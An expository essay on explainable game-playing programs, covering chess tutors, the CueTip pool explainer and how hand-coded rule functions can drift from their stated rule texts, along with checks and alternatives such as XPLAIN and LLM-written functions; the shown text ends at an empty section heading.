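Complete rules should be easiest to write for chess endings with very few pieces. Seidel (1994) wrote programs for two such endings, and the programs could comment on their own play from any starting position they covered. The endings were king and rook, and king and two bishops, each against a lone king. Seidel completed a significant part of the two-bishop ending, but not all of it.

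Seidel's method identifies the weaker side's threats, generates possible actions for the stronger side and rejects those that fail to meet the threats. The comments name these threats and actions, which makes them specific and faithful, but Seidel had to define every threat and action by hand. Sadikov and colleagues counted six types of action for just part of the two-bishop ending. Seidel suggested that the approach might extend to more complex endings. Sadikov and colleagues doubted that it could cover a whole game, because of the amount of knowledge required and because the middlegame has no such strict rules.

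Herbeck and Barth (1996) reduced the work in endings with up to four pieces by combining rules with search. Their program follows the main line until it reaches a position where a rule settles the result, and gives that rule as the explanation. In an ending with one pawn each, for example, the explanation might be that White's pawn promotes first with check while Black is badly placed. The rules only have to cover positions that the search can reach, not the starting position.

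Barth and Barth, who developed the underlying method, also let the programmer store the results of individual positions in a table. Better rules reduce search, and a larger table reduces the number of exceptions the rules must include. The table saves effort, but it does not record the reason for a result. A program that relies on the table for awkward positions will therefore explain the least about the positions that players find most confusing.

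Even experts may not know the rules that a program needs. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes how the chess specialist John Roycroft spent a year studying the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. He had a database with the perfect move for every position, but after that year he still could not reliably win many of the winning positions. Guid and colleagues had more success with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. An expert worked with a learning program to produce an ordered list of 11 rules, which relied on measurements such as the defending king's distance from the edge. At the start, the expert could not have given instructions this precise and was unaware of some of the important ideas.

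### How two experts defined a bad bishop

The clearest evidence of what this work involves comes from the chess concept of a "bad bishop", a bishop hampered by its own side's pawns on squares of its colour. Most chess players understand the idea, and the Ljubljana group behind the chess tutor wanted its program to comment on it. In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina, Guid and colleagues treat the difficulty of getting such knowledge out of experts as a major obstacle to building these systems.

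Two titled players, Guid and Jana Krivec, first wrote rules using the features in Crafty's evaluation function. Under these rules, a bishop was bad if the penalty for pawns on its colour was above one threshold and its mobility was below another. They chose the thresholds after studying Crafty's values in various positions. They then judged 200 middlegame positions and found 80 bad bishops and 120 that were not bad. Their rules were right in 59% of cases, while always answering "not bad" would have been right in 60%.

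That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because the researchers deliberately chose many positions where the rules indicated a bad bishop but were expected to be wrong. But Crafty's features were clearly unsuitable. One counted every pawn on the bishop's colour equally, although a pawn in the centre obstructs a bishop much more than one at the edge.

The researchers then used argument-based machine learning, in which a program learns rules from the 200 positions and picks a position that the rules get wrong. The experts explain that position, and the program learns again with their explanation as a constraint. If the existing measurements cannot express the explanation, the experts add a new measurement.

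After seeing the first position, they said that many black pawns were on the bishop's colour and that the central ones were especially restrictive. They then drew up a table that weighted pawns by square. A pawn on d5 counted 24, one on e6 counted 16 and one on a6 only 2, so a bishop behind all three scored 42. In a later round, an expert argued that a bishop was bad because it could reach only one square. The program then showed a position where the bishop also had little mobility but was not bad. The expert noticed that this second bishop had no obstructive pawns in front of it, and added the presence of such pawns to the argument as a condition.

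The process took 14 rounds and produced six new measurements. The table shows how often different learning methods were right before and after the experts added the measurements.

| Learning method | Crafty's features only | With the new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 71% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 89% |
| Rule learner | 73% | 91% |
| Rule learner with experts' arguments | – | 94% |

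The new measurements accounted for most of the improvement, raising the ordinary rule learner's result by 18 percentage points. Using the arguments as constraints added only three more, or about six positions out of 200. The arguments were still useful because they led the experts to those measurements. For CueTip, this suggests that time spent deciding what a "safety opportunity" consists of would help more than time spent adjusting thresholds.

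The final accuracy would probably be lower on new positions, because the experts designed the measurements while looking at mistakes in the same 200 positions and could also change their original judgements. Guid reports that the experts preferred this method to writing rules unaided, which they had found hard and time-consuming, but Guid was one of the two experts.

Možina (2018) argues more generally, in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, that experts cannot supply all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first. If so, a programmer should not expect to find a finished specification in a textbook. Classifying a bishop as bad required only a yes-or-no answer, while each CueTip function has to return a degree. Testing all 29 functions on 200 shots each would take 5,800 expert judgements, and Guid's group stopped at 200 positions because the experts' time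 was limited.

### Whether more effort gives better explanations

The rules that take the most work to code are not necessarily the most useful. Memery and colleagues do not report how often CueTip's explanations mention each rule, and their published examples are too few to show a pattern. The opening example relies on two rules that require a model of the opponent, but also on sidespin, which the program can read directly from the shot.

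The three rules most strongly correlated with failed pots, including the one on obstructing balls, all take little work to code. But judging shots by whether they pot a ball favours difficulty rules, since a good safety shot may pot nothing. These correlations therefore cannot show that the extra work of coding the value rules is wasted.

Rule 7, on the table's layout for defensive play, is slightly more doubtful than the others because it is the only rule whose values did not significantly help the language model. This may be because its function returns similar numbers for most shots, so the model could guess the grade without them. If so, the function would also give the surrogate little information.

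The 29 rules also overlap. Rules 12 and 22 both cover scratching, and rules 11 and 21 both cover rail proximity. For scratching, a programmer could save work by setting the value of rule 12 to 1 minus that of rule 22, but the second number would give the network no new information. The rail rules need more care because rule 21 treats a ball near a cushion as hard to hit, while rule 11 concerns the opportunities such a ball might offer. If both functions only measure the distance to the cushion, the second rule adds a sentence to the prompt but no information about the shot. Several other rules involve spin, so an explanation could present one fact about a shot as three separate difficulties.

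Memery and colleagues did not vary the number of rules. The nearest comparison so far is from mahjong, where giving Mxplainer many more adjustable numbers helped only slightly. Those numbers represented preferences rather than expert rules, so the result may not apply to pool.

A direct test would take fairly little work because the stored win rates do not depend on the rules. Memery and colleagues could train one surrogate without the ten rules that look beyond the current shot and another without ten rules that are easy to code, then have each play against the surrogate trained with all the rules. They would need to test the explanations separately, because the network might not need a rule about insurance balls if other rule values carry the same information, but a learner who has never heard of insurance balls could still benefit from reading about them.

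## When the stated rule and its code disagree

A rule function can measure something other than what the rule text describes, even when a programmer has put a great deal of work into it. The player reads a sentence based on the expert's text, but the number behind that sentence comes from the code. On CueTip's project page, Memery and colleagues describe its explanations as more reliable because they draw on the expert rules, but that follows only if each function matches its text.

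A player can get a false warning about sidespin because the rule and its code disagree or because the language model misreports the code's result. In the first case, a bug might make the function return 0.9 instead of 0, and the language model may report that value accurately. In the second, the function correctly returns 0, but the language model warns about sidespin anyway. A better language model would prevent only the second error.

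### How mismatches arise

The table gives an invented example for each of the main causes.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | The text describes a ball that is easy to pot from "almost anywhere", and the code accepts half the table |
| Wrong direction | A function for a low risk of scratching returns a high number when the risk is high |
| Wrong scale | A function treats a moderate distance as the longest possible one |
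| Missing context | A function reports an obstructing ball, although the shot knocks that ball out of the way first |
| Plain bug | A function measures the distance to the wrong ball |
| One-sided edit | A programmer changes a limit in the code and leaves the text alone |

Several of CueTip's rules are easy to code incorrectly from their text. Rules 12 and 22 are both called "Scratch Potential", although they should give opposite values. A programmer who went by the title could easily use one function for both, which would reverse rule 12. Under rule 19, very fast and very slow shots are both harder to control. CueTip's speeds run from 0 to 5, so dividing the speed by 5 would give a very soft shot at speed 0.5 a value of 0.1. Dividing the speed's distance from the middle of the range by 2.5 would give it 0.8. Rule 11, on balls near cushions, has no clear direction, because its text describes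 them as sometimes awkward and sometimes useful.

The CueTip paper also has small inconsistencies. Memery and colleagues label rule 19 "spin complexity" in their opening figure and "Speed Control" in the full list. This is harmless in a caption, but the same mistake in code would attach a measurement of spin to a text about speed. Their formulas also apply the rule functions to different positions. The formula for generating training data uses the position before the shot, while the one for the tuner uses the position after it. This may only be loose notation, but a programmer who followed the tuner's formula for rule 14 would measure the distances between the balls after the shot, which affect the difficulty of the next shot rather than this one.

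None of this shows that CueTip's functions are wrong. Memery and colleagues said they would share the implementation as an open-source benchmark, which would let others compare each function with the written rule it implements.

### One text, two reasonable functions

Two programmers can code the same rule differently and both match its stated wording. Suppose one codes rule 15, on cut angles, as angle/90 and another codes it as 1 − cos(angle). The table shows the grades that the same shots would get under each function, on the scale of CueTip's rule-relevance test.

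| Cut angle | Angle / 90 | Grade | 1 − cos(angle) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.22 | Low | 0.06 | Very low |
| 40° | 0.44 | Moderate | 0.23 | Low |
| 60° | 0.67 | Moderately high | 0.50 | Moderate |
| 80° | 0.89 | Very high | 0.83 | High |

Both functions return 0 for a straight shot and 1 for a 90-degree cut, and rise steadily in between. They are therefore consistent with the text, which only ranks shots. But they assign different grades to about 70% of the angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and at 40 degrees their grades differ by two.

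The full text of the rule slightly supports the cosine, because it also states that the margin for error decreases as the angle increases. The value 1 − cos(angle) is roughly the share of a straight shot's margin that the player has lost. But players may not experience difficulty in proportion to the lost margin, and checking this would require asking them.

The choice of formula also affects how the rule compares with others. If the same 60-degree shot scores 0.55 for distance, the cut angle is the bigger difficulty under one function and the smaller under the other. A player might take "the main problem is the angle" for the textbook author's judgement when it depends on which formula a programmer chose. If the language model were given the angle as well as the grade, the explanation could at least include a fact that doesn't depend on the formula.

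### Mismatches in chess programs

The Automated Chess Tutor provides an example of missing context. One of Crafty's terms lowers the value of a bishop when its own side's pawns stand on squares of the bishop's colour. If White reduces this penalty by moving some of the pawns, the bishop gains space. Sadikov and colleagues found the tutor's raw comment, that the move aims to improve "Bishop plus Pawns with respect to color", awkward but understandable here. Exchanging the bishop also removes the penalty, but they considered the same comment "completely out of place" for that move.

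Crafty's number is right both times, but the comment is correct only if the bishop is still on the board, which the term does not check. Sadikov and colleagues added a rule that detects the exchange and changes the comment to "Bad Bishop was exchanged". This works well, but someone had to think of the exchange first, and every other hidden assumption needs a similar fix.

Another of the tutor's rules produces the comment that White has the initiative against Black's king when the changes in king tropism and king safety add up to more than 60 points. As printed, the rule ignores whether the total is positive or negative, which seems to be an error. In the Kasparov–Shirov example, king tropism changed by 51 points in Black's favour. If it had changed by 61 points and king safety had stayed the same, the printed rule would have attributed Black's attack to White, unless another part of the program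 corrected it. A simpler rule produces the comment that Black has improved the pawn structure whenever the pawn term moves at least 10 points in Black's favour, but the term could move that far because White's pawns had got worse. Sadikov and colleagues noted that this rule needed more work.

The definition of a "bad bishop" also varies between programs. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Bad Bishop*, it is a bishop whose own pawns restrict its mobility, but some programs, including Crafty, count it as bad only if it has trouble moving forward. The Crafty term in the chess tutor instead depends on the colour of the squares the pawns stand on. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of Crafty or different parts of its evaluation.

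The difference matters in common positions. Suppose Black has pawns on c6, d5 and e6, all on light squares. A light-squared bishop on c8 is stuck behind them, while one on f5 is in front of them and has open diagonals. A function that counts pawns on the bishop's colour returns 3 for both. A function that measures forward mobility distinguishes them, which fits the wiki's remark that a bishop outside the pawn chain is less of a liability. If the text is only "Black has a bad bishop", a player cannot tell which definition the program used, and if the bishop is on f5, the comment could encourage Black to exchange a good piece.

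### Why strong play can hide a mismatch

CueTip's surrogate plays well, but this is weak evidence that its functions match their texts. Suppose a bug makes the cut-angle function return 1 − r instead of r, so that a straight shot gets 1 and the thinnest cut gets 0. The network can compensate for this in training. Wherever it would have given the correct value a weight of w, it can use −w and adjust a constant:

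w·r + b = −w·(1 − r) + (b + w)

Each unit in the first layer of the network starts from a weighted sum of this form. So for every network that works with the correct function, there is another that makes the same predictions with the reversed one, and the win rate need not fall. But the language model's prompt would list an extremely high cut-angle difficulty for a straight shot, and the model would probably generate an explanation that the angle makes the shot hard.

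Swapping two functions would be just as hard to detect. If the cut-angle number appeared under the distance text and vice versa, the network could learn equally well, because the order of its inputs does not matter. A mismatch could even improve play, since a function for insurance balls that actually measured the chance of potting the next ball might predict wins better than one that matched its text. The win rate tests only whether the 29 numbers contain useful information, so it cannot confirm that each number measures what its text describes.

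The strategy score is an exception, because people decided in advance which rules count as offensive or defensive. In the earlier invented example, a player asked for a defensive shot, and the safe shot B beat the attacking shot A by 1.45 to −0.10. A reversed safety function would change A's safety value from 0.2 to 0.8 and B's from 0.9 to 0.1. The totals would then be:

A: 0.70 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.50

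B: 0.55 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.65

CueTip would still choose B, but by a small margin. If A's expected win rate were 0.90 instead of 0.70, CueTip would choose an attacking shot when asked for a defensive one, and an attentive player might notice. A reversed cut-angle function would probably not cause even this mistake, since cut angles are neither offensive nor defensive. It would not affect the difficulty score either, because CueTip calculates that score from the network's predictions.

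The rule-relevance test cannot catch the fault, because Memery and colleagues treat the rule values as "ground truth". If a reversed function rated a straight shot "very high", a language model that copied this rating from its prompt would get full marks. The version of the test without rule values is more promising, because the answers of a model trained on some information about pool should differ most from the values of a reversed function. But the largest model's answers were off by almost two grades on average, which could hide all but the worst mismatches.

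The people who rated CueTip's explanations saw an animation of each shot, so some would have noticed if the program had called a straight shot sharply angled. Experienced players clearly preferred CueTip, and this is some evidence against gross errors in the functions its explanations mention most. But hardly anyone would notice a grade of "moderately high" that should have been "moderate", and a single rating for the whole explanation does not show which rule is faulty.

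Correlations with potting rates are a better check on direction. If a difficulty function works, shots with high values should pot fewer balls. Memery and colleagues found strong negative correlations for obstructing balls, multiple collisions and multiple cushions, which suggests that at least these three functions are not reversed. They did not report the direction for the other 13 difficulty rules. A positive correlation would be a reason to check the code, but would not prove a mistake. For example, if a program used heavy sidespin only on otherwise easy shots, those shots would have a high potting rate even if the sidespin made each one harder.

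### What happens when code comments go out of date

Programmers have long had a similar problem with comments, the plain-language notes they write beside their code. Comments don't affect how the program runs, even when they are false. CueTip's rule texts are also separate from the code, but they are used to produce the explanations that players read.

*Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) compared commits (saved sets of changes) that introduced a bug in open-source Apache projects with an equal number that did not. The researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to check whether comments still matched the code in changes made during the seven days before each commit. Inconsistent changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a commit that introduced a bug. The effect was strongest immediately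 after the inconsistency appeared and was weaker over a 14-day period.

The figure comes from odds ratios, so the effect is smaller than it may sound. If 20% of the harmless commits followed an inconsistent change, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that about 27% of the bug-introducing ones did. The outdated comments also may not have caused the bugs, since a programmer in a hurry may both forget to update a comment and make more mistakes in the code. An outdated comment would still be a useful warning sign, so if someone finds a mismatch in a rule function, it makes sense to check other recent changes to the code.

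When a rule's text and code disagree, the error may also be in the text. Radmanesh and colleagues describe iComment, an earlier tool that looked for contradictions between comments and code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. It covered only comments about calling functions and about locks, which stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. Of the 60 contradictions it found, 33 were errors in the code and 27 were bad comments. Similarly, a pool programmer may have departed from a textbook rule for a good reason, such as handling an exception that the expert left out, in which case the text needs correcting.

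Another study they cite, of three software projects, found that 97% of comment changes were made in the same revision as the code change. This suggests that programmers rarely go back to correct a comment they forgot to update. The best time to review a rule function's text is probably while the programmer still has the code open.

### Deriving the code and its reasons together

One way to prevent edits that change only the code or only the explanation is to produce both from the same source. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) did this for a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess.

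Swartout was looking for an alternative to two existing methods of explaining a program's behavior. Programmers could store English text beside each part of the program, but *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* pointed out that people could then change the text and the code independently. Or the program could translate its own code into English, as MYCIN did. This kept the explanation consistent with the code but gave no medical reasons. An earlier version of the digitalis program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered.

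XPLAIN starts from two kinds of knowledge. The domain model contains causal facts. For example, digitalis, high calcium and low potassium can all make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles are general methods, such as giving a patient less of a drug if they have another finding that contributes to the same danger.

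The system then writes the program in steps:

1. It takes a goal, such as anticipating a toxic reaction, and looks for a principle that achieves it.
2. It searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle, and gets high calcium and low potassium.
3. It writes code to check for each finding and reduce the dose if necessary.
4. It records which facts and which principle led to each piece of code.

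If the program prompts the doctor for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why", the answer comes from this record: digitalis and low potassium have the same dangerous effect on the heart, so the program reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low. If somebody deleted the link between calcium and this effect and ran XPLAIN again, the new program would no longer contain the calcium check or the reason for it.

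Rebuilding the program this way also uncovered a medical error. The old version treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet the new system's conditions for a sensitivity, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease instead slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys. The old program's explanation accurately described its code, but both were wrong, so checking only that they agreed would not have revealed the error.

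XPLAIN still depends on the programmer's judgement. When it needs a number, the developer has to supply it. In one of Swartout's examples, a calcium level above 11 counts as high, and the program then multiplies the dose by 0.8. A similar system for pool could use the geometry of a collision to derive the rule about cut angles and a formula for it, but someone would still have to decide where "moderately high" begins. For safety shots, the domain model would need a theory of what makes a position difficult for an opponent. XPLAIN also lets developers write parts of a program by hand. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it, and did not measure how many mismatches the method prevents.

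Swartout even saw a use for deliberate mismatches, which he called "white lies". An older version of the program reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest one used a sliding scale. He suggested explaining the simple threshold first and the real method afterwards, as a teacher might. A pool coach could do the same with cut angles. Unlike with an ordinary mismatch, the system would keep a record of how the simple version differs from the code.

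Swartout's approach led to the Explainable Expert System, a framework for building advice programs. Its uses included diagnosing faults in a space station and advising on treatment in cardiac intensive care. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed fidelity first among the qualities such a system needs. They held that it must produce its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. They ruled out templates and text written in advance because nobody can ensure that such text stays accurate as the system changes.

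CueTip fails by this standard because its rule texts are written in advance. But Moore and Paris also wanted explanations to sound natural, and the expert's text does that better than a literal translation of the grid search for insurance balls, which would be faithful but almost unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to keep the expert's sentence and add the measurement, for example that the blue ball is easy to pot from 75% of the table, so the player can see what the program counted.

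### Explanations from enforced policies

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, take explanations from the rules a program enforces. Their example program schedules nurses' work under 20 policies. It adds a penalty for every policy a schedule violates and looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

To explain why a nurse called Zelda has a particular Saturday off, the program forbids that day off, makes a new schedule and lists the policies the new schedule violates. Here, the new schedule violates Zelda's preference for having Saturdays off. This is good evidence for the real reason, because the program chooses schedules based on the penalties for violating policies.

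A programmer still writes the sentence for each policy separately, alongside its code. If Zelda's preference changed to Sunday and someone updated only the code, the explanation would still mention Saturday.

The rules are worded more strictly than they are coded. According to the explanation, the agent "must" schedule Zelda's first day off on a Saturday, but the penalty for ignoring her preference is only 3 points. Another policy is worded as a ban on understaffing a shift, but the code only penalizes it, by 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. The penalty for leaving one nurse on a shift that needs three is therefore 7 points, while the penalty for ignoring three nurses' preferences is 9, so the program would understaff the shift if these were the only options.

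Another explanation is stronger than its evidence supports. A user asks why a nurse called Howard did not get a certain day shift, and the program answers that "all possible schedules" with that shift would violate policies. But the search had stalled, and after a five-second limit the program used the latest schedule it had found. The answer includes a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but omits the possibility that an unexamined schedule might violate none.

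Twelve people read the two explanations, and for each one, nine said it made sense without rereading. The survey questions covered clarity and the amount of information, so the answers could not have shown that "must" and "all" were too strong.

### Testing the functions directly

For hand-coded rules, an expert can find a reversed function with far fewer judgements than grading 200 shots per rule would take. The expert could compare ten pairs of shots for each rule, choosing, for example, which shot in each pair has the more difficult cut angle. A function unrelated to the rule would agree with the expert on at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. Ten pairs for every rule make 290 judgements, which would take about five hours at a minute each.

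Comparing pairs tests order but not degree, so both cut-angle functions would pass. A small random sample will also tend to miss faults that appear only in unusual contexts. If a fault affects 1% of shots, 20 random shots will miss it 82% of the time, and even 200 will miss it 13% of the time. It is better to include awkward cases on purpose, as the Ljubljana group did when they chose positions likely to expose errors in their bad-bishop rules. For pool, these might include shots with no target pocket and shots that move an obstructing ball.

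Alternatively, two programmers could independently write functions from the same text and run both on thousands of simulated shots. This doubles the coding, but the expert only has to look at shots where the functions disagree. The programmers should compare the rankings and the grades separately. The two cut-angle functions would rank all the shots the same way but grade them differently, which would show that the text doesn't specify the scale. If one function were the reverse of the other, their rankings would be exactly opposite.

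This method can miss an error because both programmers read the same text and may misread it in the same way. For example, both might reuse one function for the two rules called "Scratch Potential", and their results would then agree perfectly.

Programmers can also turn parts of a rule text into automatic tests. Radmanesh and colleagues mention @TCOMMENT, a tool that tests whether Java code handles missing values and errors as its comments describe. A similar test for rule 15 would take a shot, move the object ball to make the cut angle larger, and check that the rule value goes up. It could run after every edit, so it would also catch mistakes introduced later. But programmers can write such a test only if the rule text makes clear whether the value should rise or fall. For rule 11, an expert would first have to decide when a ball near a cushion is an advantage.

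### Checking the finished explanation

The last chance to catch an error is just before the player sees the text. Klymenko (2026) built such a check for industrial sensors, described in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. When a sensor gives a strange reading, conventional software decides whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty or the data has become corrupted, and a language model then explains the decision in two or three sentences.

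A program accepts the explanation only if it passes six tests. For example, the explanation must name the cause that the software chose, use only numbers that appear in the recorded facts, and recommend a next step that suits the cause. If it fails, the operator gets a standard text instead. Klymenko used four language models to explain 260 incidents and ran one of the models through two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing brace.

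An explanation could pass the tests and still be wrong. The software had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation of these repeated the error, as the tests required. Klymenko also read 50 accepted explanations and judged four unfaithful to the evidence. Two of the 50 presented the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the time a sensor had been stuck.

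Klymenko's results give little support for using a language model as a second opinion on the software. Given the evidence but not the software's decision, the best of the four models found the right cause in 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the software. It disagreed with the software 98 times, and the software was wrong in nine of those cases, or about 9%. Since the software was wrong in 10% of all incidents, checking only the disagreements would have found errors no faster than checking incidents at random. These were fairly small models that could run on a single graphics card, and today's strongest models might be much better at spotting a faulty rule function.

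A similar check could help CueTip with reporting mistakes. It could compare every difficulty in the explanation with the recorded grade and, for example, reject a warning about sidespin when the sidespin value is low. But when the code disagrees with the stated rule, the check could make the explanation worse. Suppose the cut-angle function is reversed and the language model, which also receives the ball positions, correctly writes that a shot is nearly straight and the angle is easy. The check would reject this correct sentence because the recorded difficulty is "extremely high".

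## Whether good explanations require hand-coded rules

Writing and checking a rule function takes so much work that it would be useful to do without one. CueTip's design suggests an argument that this is impossible:

1. To explain a move by citing an expert rule, a program needs to know how far the rule applies to that move.
2. Only a hand-written rule function supplies this reliably.
3. Each function costs work.
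4. Therefore, better explanations cost more work.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that explanations improve as a program gains functions. The Island Game experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people who saw the longest rule explained did worse than people who saw no explanation. The coding in step 3 is also less work than it sounds, because a programmer writes each function once and can then use it to explain any number of moves by any agent.

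Step 2 is the most doubtful. Memery and colleagues call language models "inherently ill-suited" to reasoning about how physical objects move. Their test seemed to confirm this, since Llama's average error was 1.95 steps without the rule values and 0.43 with them in the prompt. But that model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Hand-written functions can also be unreliable. When two titled chess players first wrote rules for identifying a bad bishop, the rules did slightly worse than always answering "not bad". An alternative therefore only has to be as reliable as the functions people actually write.

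### Asking a language model to apply the rule

The alternative that takes the least work is to give a language model the rule text and the position and have it estimate how far the rule applies. This requires no hand-coded functions, so adding a 30th rule means writing one sentence.

Chess results suggest that newer models would do this much better than Llama did. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated chess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, two leading models from earlier in 2026. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. A human player rated 2200 can usually recognise an exposed king or a bad bishop. But this is only indirect evidence, because choosing good moves is a different skill from grading a position on a seven-step scale.

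Their own model, QUEEN, explains chess moves without any rule functions. Extra layers give its 3-billion-parameter language model access to the internal activity of the chess network Leela. The researchers trained these layers on questions such as which pieces stand on the g-file, or which pieces would attack a certain square after a given series of moves, and used ordinary code to compute the answers. They then trained QUEEN on explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6-Sol.

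QUEEN improved further by explaining the positions after its most promising moves, combining those explanations into a better explanation of the original position, and training on the result. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. The version trained on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation lost more than half of its early lead within four rounds, so QUEEN could become a very strong player without the hand-written terms.

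People still had to write code for QUEEN, but only to answer questions that the rules of chess settle, so they did not have to define a "bad bishop". QUEEN's explanations may still use the term in a sense that no expert would accept. The evaluation might not reveal such errors. Language models rated the explanations for coherence, on which QUEEN came close to GPT-5.6-Sol, but a coherent explanation of a strong move can still misdescribe the position.

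A language model may also apply a different rule from the one in the text. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gives an example from a game called "farmers". The game's formal description left out two rules about what happens to a player's other goods after the player buys or grows something. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omissions when asked directly. But when the models had to predict the next state of the game, they applied the missing rules without saying so, which made their predictions wrong under that description.

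Something similar could happen with CueTip's ambiguous rule about balls near cushions. A language model might decide separately for each shot whether such a ball is awkward or useful. Its decisions could be sensible, perhaps more so than a fixed formula's, but a player could not tell how it had interpreted the rule.

Speed is a bigger problem for a program like CueTip, which may need about 900 sets of rule values, or 26,100 individual values, to suggest one shot. A large language model is too slow to produce that many, so in practice it could grade only the shot that CueTip had already chosen. The explanation would then rely on grades that CueTip hadn't used, so it could be accurate about the shot but unfaithful to how CueTip chose it.

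One way round this is to use the language model only during training. It could grade the 2,500 training shots on all 29 rules, giving 72,500 grades, and a small network could learn to reproduce them. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between game-playing agents, gives some support for this approach. It concludes that language models are valuable as sources of knowledge and for extracting features, while the program that plays can be orders of magnitude smaller. But each rule's definition would then be hidden inside a network, and an expert could check it only by looking at examples.

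### Letting a language model write the function

A language model could instead read the rule text once and write the rule function. The function would run as fast as hand-written code and apply the rule to every shot in the same way, and a programmer could read it.

Researchers already use language models to write code for games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), the prompt contains a description of the game, the required form of the function and a set of unit tests, which are small checks the code must pass. The model suggests several versions and revises those that fail. *AutoHarness* (2026) uses a similar prompt with boards from actual play and feedback on the errors that occurred. It also prompts the model to estimate the game's progress as a value between 0 and 1, the same range as a CueTip rule value.

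This works well for the rules of a game because a test can compare the position the code predicts after a move with the one the game produces. Expert rules rarely come with such tests. Both formulas for the cut angle would pass any test based on the textbook's wording, and no simulation can determine how much of the table counts as "almost anywhere". Instead of writing the code, an expert would have to write the tests, choosing some positions and deciding what the function should return for each.

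*MINDGAMES* includes an example from Codenames, in which players give one-word clues to help teammates guess their team's words without leading them to the opponents' words or to the "assassin", which loses the game. Some agents had a language model generate code to check possible clues against these words. Checking whether a clue contains a forbidden word is easy to code, but defining how strongly a clue would remind a teammate of one is much harder, and CueTip's functions have to do something closer to the latter.

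*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) tested agents that language models had written to plan and compete for profit in a market. The code had no syntax bugs, but it was often badly designed. For example, the models struggled to write an admissible heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. Some search methods need one to guarantee the cheapest plan. Without it, they still produce a plan, but a cheaper one may exist. The agents' profits ranged from 19% higher than a simple template program's to 194% lower, which was a net loss.

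Models have become much better at coding since 2025, so they probably make fewer such mistakes now. But these results do not show how often a model-written function would measure something other than what the rule describes. To find out, researchers could have a current model code all 29 of CueTip's rules and ask experts to compare pairs of shots, as they might for hand-written functions.

Language models would also make it easy to write each function several times and look for disagreements without a second programmer. But copies of one model may be even more likely than two programmers to misread a text in the same way.

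### Inventing concepts from an agent's play

Another approach is to look for rules in a good agent's play instead of in a textbook. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) extracted concepts from recorded play in three simple video games. In Getout, the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. In Loot, the player collects keys and opens the matching locks. In Threefish, the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones.

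The researchers gave EXPIL the positions of the objects, ways to measure the distance and direction between two objects, and a test for whether an object is absent. A trained agent played each game, and the researchers kept 800 states for each action it could take. For Getout, EXPIL divided distance into 100 ranges and direction into 90. Each range for a pair of objects became a possible concept, such as the enemy being between 0.04 and 0.05 units away.

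EXPIL scores each concept by its necessity and sufficiency for an action. Of the states where the agent took the action, necessity is the share in which the concept is true. Of the states where it did something else, sufficiency is the share in which the concept is false. Suppose the enemy was within a certain range in 720 of the 800 states where the agent jumped, and in 160 of the 1,600 where it did something else. That range would have a necessity of 720/800 = 0.9 and a sufficiency of (1,600 − 160)/1,600 = 0.9, so it would be a good candidate for a rule about when to jump.

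A single narrow range is rarely true, so EXPIL joins several, then removes the least useful ones. In Getout, this produced a concept that is true when the enemy is between 0.04 and 0.08 units away. Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe distance for jumping. EXPIL combines such concepts into rules and learns a weight for each rule by playing the game. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | Random moves | Human players | Neural agent | Earlier rule learner | EXPIL |
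|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

EXPIL matched human players in Getout and came close to the neural agent in Loot, but it was far behind people in Threefish. The earlier rule learner normally relies on hand-written concepts for each game. Without them, it did worse than random play in two of the three games.

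EXPIL needs much less of this work, but people still decided that distance and direction were worth measuring. In pool, they would probably have to add obstruction and spin, as well as the opponent's options, which are much harder to code. Some of the learned rules are also strange, such as jumping when the enemy is at the "safe" distance and the door lies in a direction between 184 and 188 degrees. This rule may reflect the game's layout rather than anything a player should learn. When several rules apply, EXPIL chooses between them using learned weights, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain this choice logically.

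Invented concepts still carry a risk of mismatch between text and code, because someone has to put them into words. EXPIL's jumping concept is named "InvP1", and its code checks only a distance. The word "safe" is the researchers' interpretation. A textbook rule may be coded incorrectly, whereas an invented concept starts as code and may then be described incorrectly.

### Testing rules by enforcing them

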